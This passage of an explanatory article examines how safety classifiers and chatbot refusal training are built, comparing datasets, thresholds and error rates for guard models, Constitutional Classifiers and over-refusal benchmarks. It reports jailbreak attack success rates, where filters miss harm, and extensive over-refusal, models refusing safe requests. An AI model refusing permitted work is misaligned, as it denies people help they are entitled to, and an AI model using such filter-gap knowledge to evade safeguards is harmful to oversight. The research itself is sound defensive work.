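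The later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and safe entries. Half of the entries were versions of others, edited just enough to reverse the label, such as by replacing an ethnic group with the local council as the target of a complaint. The final classifier caught 95% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 7% of the safe ones. Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold alone can't achieve. But the balanced ratio, the edits and the extra data were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues also gave annotators prompts that targeted weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests. They didn't test the classifier on ordinary posts.

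A German project collected 10,996 adversarial examples, 42.4% of them hateful. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) reports that combining rounds that used different collection methods led to more consistent improvements than using one method.

Studies of other language tasks suggest that how much adversarial training hurts performance on ordinary inputs depends on the amount and mixture of data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests and worse on varied tests from other sources. *Models in the Loop* (2021) found only a slight loss on standard questions and suggests that more data, or mixing in some ordinary data, may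 reduce it. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but adversarial data was ahead after 20. Dinan and colleagues stopped after three rounds on single messages, so their result may describe only the early stage. None of the three studies of other tasks separates false alarms from misses.

### Recent guard models

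False alarms rose after Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier against the bypass Amazon had reported, which may be a more recent example of the same effect. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with a classifier trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, so the increase could come from the adversarial examples, the threshold or both.

In a broader test, *TRACE* (2026) measured the errors of 18 current guard models on prompts, reasoning and answers. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates on all three, but the 18 models differ in too many ways to tell whether their training examples are the cause.

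The guard models in *PGuard* (2026) wrongly blocked about 6–15% of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 3.7–5.1% of ordinary text queries. Retraining on adversarial examples could raise the first rate without changing the second much.

### Counting uncertain labels as harmful

Redwood counted "Unsure" as injurious for all four classifiers, so we can't tell from its results how much that choice mattered. In *AEGIS* (2024), Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA came close to testing it separately. They gave annotators a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous text, which made up about 13% of their dataset. They then trained two versions of Meta's Llama Guard on the same examples, counting "Needs Caution" as unsafe for the defensive version and as safe for the permissive one.

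| Test set | Average precision, defensive | Average precision, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The two versions ranked text about equally well, but their F1 scores differed by up to nine points. The permissive version scored higher on the two sets with permissive labelling rules and lower on Aegis, as Qwen3Guard's loose mode did. Ghosh and colleagues don't report false alarms and misses separately, but we would expect this pattern if the defensive version simply blocked more.

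Part of the gap on Aegis comes from the scoring. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations on this dataset count the ambiguous items as unsafe. The test set has 148 of them and 639 clearly unsafe items. A permissive model that matched its training labels perfectly would therefore miss 19% of the items counted as unsafe.

The equal average precision on Aegis suggests that a different threshold could undo most of the effect. If the permissive version had ranked ambiguous items among the clearly safe ones, its average precision should have dropped, because Aegis counts those items as harmful. Relabelling also changed the unsafe share of the full dataset, which is 48% under the permissive rule and 61% under the defensive one. The higher share would by itself raise scores.

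NVIDIA has since used both rules. *Aegis2.0* (2025) counts "Needs Caution" as safe in all its experiments and leaves a defensive version for future work. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's video-generating models, uses the original defensive version to screen prompts. If this filter classifies a prompt as unsafe, the user gets an error message instead of a video.

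## Refusal training on hard harmful prompts, with and without safe ones

The filters described so far are separate from the systems they guard, but a chatbot can also refuse a request itself. Developers teach it when to refuse through fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on example prompts paired with the responses they want.

A chatbot's refusal is text, so developers usually have no score to compare with a threshold. The chatbot may open with an apology, or answer half of a question and decline the rest. Developers can raise the threshold of a guard model that blocks too much, but they usually fix a chatbot that refuses too much by changing the training mix and fine-tuning again. Mistakes in a chatbot's training mix therefore take more work to undo.

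### Early evidence on the share of safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models' answers much less harmful. With 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was too cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing requests that a model should answer). Scores on general ability hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

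*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of the same name, also describes varying the amount of safety data, but during reinforcement learning. According to Bianchi and colleagues, Meta's results suggest that safety data reduces helpfulness only slightly if there is enough helpfulness data. But average helpfulness on ordinary requests can stay high even if the model refuses the few that sound dangerous.

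*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that training a model on a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough for it to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three newer chat models on school maths. Mixes that made the models safer generally also made them refuse more safe XSTest prompts. But increasing the share of one noisy safety dataset made the models less safe.

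Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models were too cautious partly because the training set had too few safe prompts that resembled harmful ones. A 2026 experiment measured the effect of adding such prompts.

### Finding hard prompts from the model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two of Meta's chat models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. They took their prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. They chose the training examples for each model as follows:

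1. Have the model answer each of 5,000 harmful jailbreaks 64 times.
2. Let three guard models vote on whether each answer is harmful. The share of harmful answers is the prompt's hardness.
3. Drop prompts that never or always led to a harmful answer. The model has nothing to correct on the former, and on the latter it produced no safe answer to learn from.
4. Pair each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe answers.
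5. Sort the prompts by hardness and train on the hardest half.

The larger model never failed on 2,607 of the prompts and always failed on five, which left 2,388 that it failed on only some of the time. Every prompt in the hardest half had produced a harmful answer at least six times in 64. Choosing prompts this way is adversarial sampling, but it measures how often the model fails instead of how uncertain the model is.

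For comparison, the researchers also trained on a random half of the same 2,388 prompts. They then repeated both runs, alternating each harmful prompt with a safe one that looked like a jailbreak, such as an elaborate role-play with a harmless request. Each safe prompt came with an answer the model had given when it didn't refuse.

In the table, attack success is the share of harmful WildJailbreak prompts that got a harmful answer, which corresponds to a miss rate. The other columns are false-alarm rates. The third column covers two sets of safe prompts that look like jailbreaks, one from WildJailbreak and one from another collection, WildGuardMix.

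| Model and training | Attack success | Safe jailbreak-like prompts refused | Plain safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hardest half only | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random half only | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |
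| 3B, no further training | 20.1% | 14.3%, 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest half only | 1.1% | 90.0%, 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half only | 0.9% | 91.4%, 92.3% | 43.5% |
| 3B, hardest half, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2%, 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half, mixed | 6.8% | 52.4%, 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models refused most safe prompts that looked like jailbreaks and a third to a half of plain safe ones. Because every training prompt was harmful, a model could fit all the examples by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak. Fine-tuning itself explains little of the increase in refusals of safe prompts. When Gupta and colleagues trained the larger model on the same number of plain safe prompts, refusals of safe prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

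### What mixing repaired

On the 8B model, adding safe prompts to the refusal training cut refusals of jailbreak-like safe prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, and of plain safe prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%. It also raised attack success by three to five percentage points. The resulting model still refused much more often than the original.

The results on harmful prompts from WildGuardMix are less encouraging. The attack success rate was 3.2% for the original 8B model. After mixed training, it was 2.9% with the hardest half and 4.4% with the random half. Gupta and colleagues write that all the mixed models stayed well below the original on every safety test, but their table contradicts this. On WildGuardMix, the model trained on the random half made more errors of both kinds than before training.

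We can roughly estimate whether training helped the models tell harmful jailbreaks from safe lookalikes or only made them more cautious. Suppose the original 8B model had a hidden danger score that followed the bell curves used earlier for hate speech detectors. If a developer could lower its threshold until attack success on WildJailbreak fell to a given level, we can calculate how many jailbreak-like safe prompts it would refuse:

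| Training | Attack success | Refusals if only the threshold moved | Actual refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 29% | 30% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 37% | 49% |
| Hardest half only | 2.1% | 53% | 84% |

By this estimate, training on harmful prompts alone made the model worse at telling harmful prompts from safe ones, and mixing in safe prompts reversed some or all of that loss. No run did better than simply changing the refusal threshold would have, had that been possible. For the 3B model, the same calculation suggests that mixing reversed only part of the loss. The estimate is crude because a model can also respond harmlessly to a jailbreak without refusing it.

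The way the researchers chose safe prompts may have limited the benefit of mixing them with harmful ones. They had the model answer each candidate safe prompt four times and dropped the roughly 9% that it refused every time. This excluded the safe prompts the model handled worst, even though the researchers had chosen harmful prompts because the model made mistakes on them.

### What hardness changed

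Hardness made little difference when the models trained only on harmful prompts. When they also trained on safe prompts, the hardest half led to about three points less attack success than the random half, but 11 to 19 points more refusals of jailbreak-like safe prompts. Refusals of plain safe prompts showed no consistent difference. In these runs, harder prompts mostly acted like a lower threshold, reducing misses but increasing false alarms.

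Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to make finer distinctions from the easier prompts in the random half. Their comparison probably understates the effect of hardness, since about half of the random prompts would also have been in the hardest half. Neither half included prompts on which the model had never failed.

In the DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared training on harmful prompts that a model had answered unsafely with training on ones it already refused. They gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its target response, so the wording of the responses couldn't explain any difference. In all three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely reduced attack success more.

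### Matching safe prompts to harmful ones

The mixed runs changed both the ratio and the composition of the training set, because they added safe prompts to a set that had none, and all the added prompts looked like jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues argue that this resemblance matters, but they didn't try adding safe prompts that don't look like jailbreaks.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made a similar comparison. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove only the harmful intent. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and fine-tuned it on the harmful prompts plus either the 248 resulting safe prompts or about 22,000 general instructions.

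| Test | Before fine-tuning | With 22,000 general instructions | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard safe prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Attack success (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The model refused almost every maths problem after training with the larger set of safe examples, which should have led to fewer refusals if the ratio alone mattered. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method can misclassify individual answers, but such errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

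When the matched prompts were rewritten to be less similar to the harmful ones, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55–60%, while attack success fell from 8% to about 4%. Each rewrite replaced an original, so the number of safe prompts should have stayed the same. This result is therefore better evidence that the composition of the training data matters. A phrase such as "filing cabinet" probably acts like the football words in the hate speech data, and matched safe prompts counter this. They can also cause more misses, as with the alarming word.

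### FalseReject: producing hard safe prompts in bulk

Matched prompts can only be as varied as the harmful prompts they come from. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a larger supply: 16,000 safe prompts that look harmful, in 44 categories. The process, which the team ran with language models in every role, works like this:

1. One model extracts people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts in existing datasets.
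2. A generator uses them to write a prompt that appears dangerous but is harmless.
3. A discriminator judges whether the prompt is really unsafe, and the generator uses its feedback to write a more convincing one.
4. Four chat models try to answer. The prompt survives only if at least one refuses.
5. A final model checks that the prompt is in fact harmless.

The team then removed near-duplicates and balanced the categories. People also checked that each of the 1,100 prompts in the test set could be answered safely.

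The resulting benchmark is hard because the process selects for refusals. The next table gives the average refusal rate of the same eight chat models, most from 2024, on five over-refusal benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Safe prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 6% |
| XSTest | 250 | 12% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 14% |
| OKTest | 350 | 20% |
| FalseReject test set | 1,100 | 41% |

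Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 18% of XSTest prompts and 84% of FalseReject prompts. Both tests are built from difficult cases, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the model refuses ordinary users.

The training set's responses also differ from those in the other experiments. Each one describes the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answers the safe one in detail, and explains what could be dangerous about the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models that had no earlier chat or safety training, using 12,000 general examples with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Tulu 3 contains general instructions, and OpenThoughts contains worked reasoning. Each score is the share of prompts that the model handled acceptably.

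| Training data | Safe prompts, FalseReject | Safe prompts, OR-Bench (hard) | Harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 57% | 45% | 95% |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 99% | 65% | 96% |
| OpenThoughts | 97% | 98% | 33% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Over-refusal fell sharply with Tulu 3, and safety improved sharply with OpenThoughts. Adding only safe prompts made a model handle harmful ones better, probably because the responses teach it to look for a dangerous reading and withhold help with it. The safe examples in the other two experiments, by contrast, simply answer the request.

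But the scoring favours safe partial answers, which engage with the request and leave out anything harmful, because it counts them as acceptable for both safe and harmful prompts. A model that answered every prompt this way would score 100% in every column. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models learning this format, and users with harmless questions may still find the answers incomplete. The smaller gain on OR-Bench with Tulu 3 also suggests that part of the benefit is specific to prompts produced by the same process.

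Training on FalseReject didn't make the models easier to jailbreak. On Qwen 2.5 7B, one form of the automated attack AutoDAN succeeded 87% of the time before the training and 84.5% after. With 200 test prompts, a difference that small could be due to chance.

### Is weak reasoning the real cause?

Some researchers think over-refusal is mainly a failure to consider context. On this view, a model that understood why "kill" is harmless in a question about weeds would answer the question whatever the training mix. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) supports this, reporting that models fine-tuned to reflect on safety before answering had fewer false refusals than models fine-tuned without that step. The 3B model's higher refusal rates after mixed training also fit this view, since smaller models generally reason less well.

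The best evidence for the objection comes from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026). They used the same 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 general ones throughout, and changed only the responses to the harmful prompts. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered two kinds of test prompt.

| Response to harmful training prompts | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) |
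|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2%, 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 4%, 5% |

Over-refusal can therefore fall by half or more even when the training prompts stay the same. The polite opening did almost as much harm as the refusal, so the problem seems to be a fixed opening that the model can produce without using the request. The gap persisted when Kim and Kim used larger safety datasets.

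Still, reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues raised one model's refusal rate from about 20% to 80%, then lowered it to between 30% and 51%, by changing the prompts it trained on. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between model size and over-refusal on FalseReject's prompts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with 78% of them, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 56%. Among models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%, but OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ did worse than the average model without such training.

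*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training models to assess harmfulness as a step in their reasoning. Models trained on 500 examples still refused too many harmless requests. With 3,000 examples, over-refusal almost disappeared, which the paper tentatively attributes to wider coverage of harmful and harmless patterns.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to responses whose prompts contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of safe questions containing it, down from 88%, while its answer rate for safe questions about drugs or stealing didn't change. Questions about money were an exception, with the answer rate falling from 60% to 42% whichever other word the researchers chose. But the model mostly became more cautious about the words that had appeared alongside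 the refusal. The prompts determine which words those are, and the form of the response affects how heavily the model relies on them.

### Adjusting refusals after training

Some methods reduce over-refusal without retraining, although none is as simple as moving a threshold. Kim and Kim tested two on the model trained to give stock refusals followed by reasons. Self-CD, which compares the model's outputs under different emphases on safety as it writes, raised the share of XSTest prompts the model answered from 39% to 50%. SCANS, which shifts the model's internal activations, raised it to 52% without increasing compliance with harmful prompts. Removing the stock refusals from the training data instead raised it to 71%, and adding SCANS to that model raised it by only three more points.

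## Covering a written list of categories: Constitutional Classifiers and HaloGuard

The FalseReject team spread its hard safe prompts over 44 categories. Some guard model developers build the whole training set from a written list in this way, harmful examples included:

1. Write a list of the kinds of content the filter should block and the kinds it should allow.
2. Have language models generate examples for every entry.
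3. Vary the form of the examples, for instance by translating or rewording them.
4. Train the filter on the result.

This is coverage sampling applied to text. Developers can use it to train a filter on harms that have never appeared in their traffic. They can also change the filter's policy by editing the list and generating new data.

The list also determines how common each kind of input is in the training set. For a guard model that protects AI agents, *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) listed 185 variants of risk and kept about 1,000 examples of each in one round of generation. A variant that users attempt every day would get about as many examples as one they never attempt. Splitting one variant into two would have doubled its share of the data without any change in real use.

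### Anthropic's list of harmless topics

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used this method to stop the company's Claude models from helping people make chemical weapons. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as Claude writes it and can stop Claude before it finishes.

The harmful half of the list covers acquiring, producing and using the most dangerous chemicals. The harmless half has three groups:

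- harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking or fireworks
- harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, which this filter should ignore
- everyday topics, such as gardening advice.

Some of the everyday entries share words with the harmful entries. They include purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing "release systems" for a computer program. Examples generated from these entries are hard safe examples, which would be rare in a random sample of traffic.

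A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then translated, reworded and otherwise altered them. They also added ordinary harmless text from outside contractors instead of Claude's users, so the safe examples didn't follow the proportions of Claude's real traffic.

Safe examples can also be too close to harmful ones. An earlier prototype was trained partly on examples from automated red teaming, in which a language model invents new attacks. Sharma and colleagues left these examples out of the chemical weapons version because the supposedly harmless ones were so similar to the forbidden categories that they made the labels noisier.

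### How safe examples can reduce misses

The team set the thresholds using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits on false alarms. The filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. The false-alarm rate on single WildChat questions could be at most 5%.

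When developers hold the false-alarm rate fixed like this, better safe examples can reduce misses. Suppose a filter may block at most 5 of 1,000 safe test inputs. Many safe inputs that resemble harmful ones get high scores, so the developer must set the threshold at 0.97, and only half of the harmful inputs score that high. After the developer adds safe examples and retrains, the lookalikes score lower, and only five safe inputs score 0.60 or more. The developer can then lower the threshold to 0.60, which might catch 90% of the harmful inputs even if their scores haven't changed.

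Sharma and colleagues tested their harmless list by training classifiers without the examples generated from it, but still with the contractors' harmless text. Including the examples from the list improved robustness by over 40%. The researchers think these examples helped the classifiers recognise the harmless queries used to set the thresholds, as in the illustration above.

Removing safe examples also raises the harmful share of the training set, but resetting the threshold should cancel most of that effect. Some of the 40% may still come from having more examples of any kind, because larger training sets also reduced misses at a fixed false-alarm rate in a separate experiment.

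The team also removed the three groups of harmless examples one at a time. Every removal made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that checks answers, but no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Even examples about unrelated crimes and everyday topics helped the classifiers learn the limits of their task.

### Refusals on real traffic

The team designed the prototype and set its thresholds mainly to resist attacks, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version covering the same range of weapons refused about 1.74%. The chemical weapons version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over Claude without classifiers.

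After the prototype, the team greatly expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and varied the examples in more ways. The new thresholds alone could explain much of the drop from 44%. However, the improved version also stopped more of the attacks people had tried on the prototype, which a higher threshold wouldn't do. This comparison somewhat favours the improved version, since nobody had designed those attacks to defeat it.

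In preliminary experiments, the team also looked for harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, added them to the list as categories and retrained the classifier, which reduced false alarms. Anthropic made a similar change in 2026, when it added exemptions for benign uses to Fable 5's biology rules. Updating the list this way combines coverage sampling with adversarial sampling, because developers choose new categories based on the filter's errors.

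The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers* reports that the increase wasn't statistically significant. Extra refusals also vary widely between users. On top of Claude's own refusals, the classifiers blocked another 3.4% of WildChat conversations about chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

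Sharma and colleagues attribute the high false alarm rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. In their tests, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of robustness. The list may also have contributed, since many of its harmless chemistry entries concern household products or high school classes. A working chemist is more likely to ask questions that those entries don't cover.

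### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored conversations without blocking any. A probe that needs little compute reads Claude's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier for a second check. The probe can flag traffic readily because most of its false alarms never reach the user. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system uses about 1% more compute.

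The paper contrasts 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but most of that drop probably doesn't come from the new design. The team tested the older design with a list that covered more kinds of weapons and thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. In the table, which compares four systems, a high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

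| System | Real traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The newer systems seem to have missed fewer attacks without raising more false alarms. But the number of successful attacks is small. At the older design's rate, testers would have expected about four successes in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

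Filters with the same false-alarm rate on one sample can have different rates for some groups of users. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A developer who compared the filters only on WildChat would have missed this difference.

### HaloGuard: two kinds of safe examples

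Anthropic hasn't released its classifiers' weights, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes open guard models built with a similar method. They screen users' prompts for 29 areas of harm, from fraud to terrorism. The full list has 2,940 subcategories, including 524 for ordinary harmless topics such as cooking and programming. The training, validation and test data together contain 1.26 million records.

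| Kind of record | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful category | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless topics | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The team separated the two kinds of harmless record because each corrects a different kind of false alarm. A fire investigator who asks about accelerants may set off a filter because the question resembles one an arsonist might ask. Someone with an everyday question may set it off with an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. Examples about accelerants wouldn't do much to prevent false alarms caused by tone or formatting.

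For every harmful subcategory, the team wrote a matching safe one that kept the topic and much of the vocabulary but changed the purpose. The arson entry lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, such as "accelerant", and legitimate uses such as forensic science. The generator then writes each harmful prompt together with a matching safe one. It imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of existing harmful and safe prompts to stop the filter from learning the style of machine-written text.

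This pairing makes sensitive words weaker evidence of harm than they may be in real use. The filter is then less likely to flag the fire investigator by mistake, but it could also miss harmful prompts, as in the earlier example of the alarming word. The ordinary harmless records don't restore the natural frequencies, because the team wrote many of them to resemble harmful prompts too.

### HaloGuard's errors

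On seven English benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 90.9, a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. The results for the 4-billion-parameter version are inconsistent. The abstract and one table give a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and the same table gives a miss rate of 9.6%. Another table gives a false-alarm rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, so it is unclear whether the larger model mainly reduces false alarms or misses.

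The smaller model beat every other open guard model in the comparison, including some that were many times larger. It led the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by 4.7 points, but the scores listed for Qwen3Guard match its strict mode. If Qwen3Guard were scored in its better mode on each benchmark, as in its own headline average, the lead would shrink to about one point. HaloGuard's training data also drew on the training portions of ToxicChat and WildGuard, and its lead over the other models was largest on those two benchmarks, so some of its advantage may come from training on examples in a similar style.

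The team reviewed 1,420 errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were safe prompts that the benchmarks had mislabelled, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Only 3% of the false alarms were labelling mistakes. After these corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell to 3.1%. The reviewers judged each prompt by HaloGuard's own list, so the corrected rate measures how well the model follows that list, and a developer with a stricter policy should expect more misses.

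*HaloGuard 1.0* reports no experiment varying the shares of the three kinds of record, so its results can't show whether 47.9% is a good choice. The closest evidence comes from adding other languages. In one early version, safe translations made up about two thirds of the data, and the filter caught less harm on English benchmarks, as the ratio formula predicts. The paper gives no error rates for this version.

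Another early version of the training set included translations of harmful prompts but not of safe ones, so Chinese characters were a reliable sign of harm. The filter trained on it gave a near-certain harmful score to the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The team fixed this by translating both members of each pair into 46 languages besides English.

The fix was only partial. The next table gives the smaller model's results by language group.

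| Language group | Harmful share of training records | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that the high false-alarm rates in the last two groups are partly due to their small share of harmful records. The European and Semitic group had an even smaller harmful share and the fewest false alarms, and a smaller harmful share should make a filter less likely to flag text. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, since all three groups had roughly the same number of records per language. Poor translations are one possible cause, but nobody has tested this. Misses were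 also more common in the last two groups, and moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

### SingGuard-NSFA: three sources and a cap

Li and colleagues at Ant Group used 74 language models to write pairs of risky and safe examples for SingGuard-NSFA. It screens for threats such as stolen passwords and malicious code. In its fast mode, each broad area of risk has its own small classifier, which can train on up to three negative examples for every risky one. These come from three sources:

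- safe partners of the risky examples, up to one for each risky example
- risky examples from other areas, which this classifier should ignore
- other safe examples.

The team splits the rest of the allowance evenly between the last two sources. For the classifier that detects prompt injection (instructions planted to hijack an agent), this gave 106,265 risky examples, 88,400 safe partners, 99,724 examples from other areas and 115,197 other safe ones. Even the last group isn't a sample of ordinary requests, because all the data came from the paired generation process, in which a model was asked to make each of these safe examples resemble some risk. HaloGuard, by contrast, has separate categories for everyday topics.

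The cap limits how many safe examples each classifier sees, but the final ratio depends on how many are available. The classifier for hazardous answers had 1.48 safe examples for each risky one, while the classifier for leaked secrets had the full three. Li and colleagues still set every threshold at 0.5. By the ratio formula, evidence that scores 0.50 at three to one would score 0.67 at 1.48 to one. The classifier for hazardous answers therefore probably flags text on weaker evidence than the one for leaked secrets, only because fewer safe examples were available for it.

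Training on this kind of data can make a filter much more cautious. The team kept Meta's Llama Guard 3 unchanged and trained new classifiers on its internal representations. On the team's own test of user requests, the miss rate fell from 47% to 6%, but the false-alarm rate rose from about 2% to 23%. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. Part of the change comes from a different definition of harm, since Meta didn't design Llama Guard 3 for most of these threats.

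SingGuard's own 9-billion-parameter model did better. The table shows its errors in the slower mode, where it writes out its reasoning. The false-alarm rates are again calculated from precision and recall.

| Test | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| User requests generated from the same list of risks | 4% | 1.4% |
| User requests adapted from five outside datasets | 33% | 2.4% |

On the outside data, the model caught almost as much harm but flagged eight times the share of safe requests. The outside test probably overstates the problem for ordinary users, because its safe requests came from datasets about attacks. The strongest competing model wrongly flagged 73% of them. The team's own test may be too easy. The team generated it with different prompts and removed near-copies of training examples, but it covers the same risks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that testing on their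 own data may inflate the results. They compared two ways of generating examples but didn't test the three sources of negatives separately, so it isn't known which source prevents the most false alarms.

### What a written list leaves out

A list can omit a kind of harm because its authors didn't think of it or chose a narrow scope. HaloGuard's list covers requests for harmful help, so the model scores a plain insult near zero. A social media company that used it to moderate posts would miss most such abuse. SingGuard's list covers 8 of the 17 threats to AI agents in a guide from OWASP, a software security organisation. Most of the others involve several messages or several agents, so a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect them.

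The list can also leave out ways of writing a prompt. HaloGuard has examples in English and 46 other languages, but each translated example uses only one language. The paper acknowledges that it only partly covers prompts that mix Hindi and English, although many people write that way. Developers could add such prompts, but only after noticing that the list lacked them.

The list also doesn't show how often people make each request. Anthropic partly makes up for this by using real conversations to set thresholds, which controls the average false-alarm rate but not the rate for particular users, such as chemists. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training future classifiers on data that better represents real traffic. This would add safe requests that nobody thought to list, but developers would still need the list for harms too rare to appear in that traffic.

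## Inputs missing from the training set: Gemini's cyber-misuse probes

Developers sometimes deliberately leave a kind of input out of a training set. When Google DeepMind built probes to catch people who ask its language model Gemini for help with cyberattacks, it left out very long inputs because training on them was too expensive.

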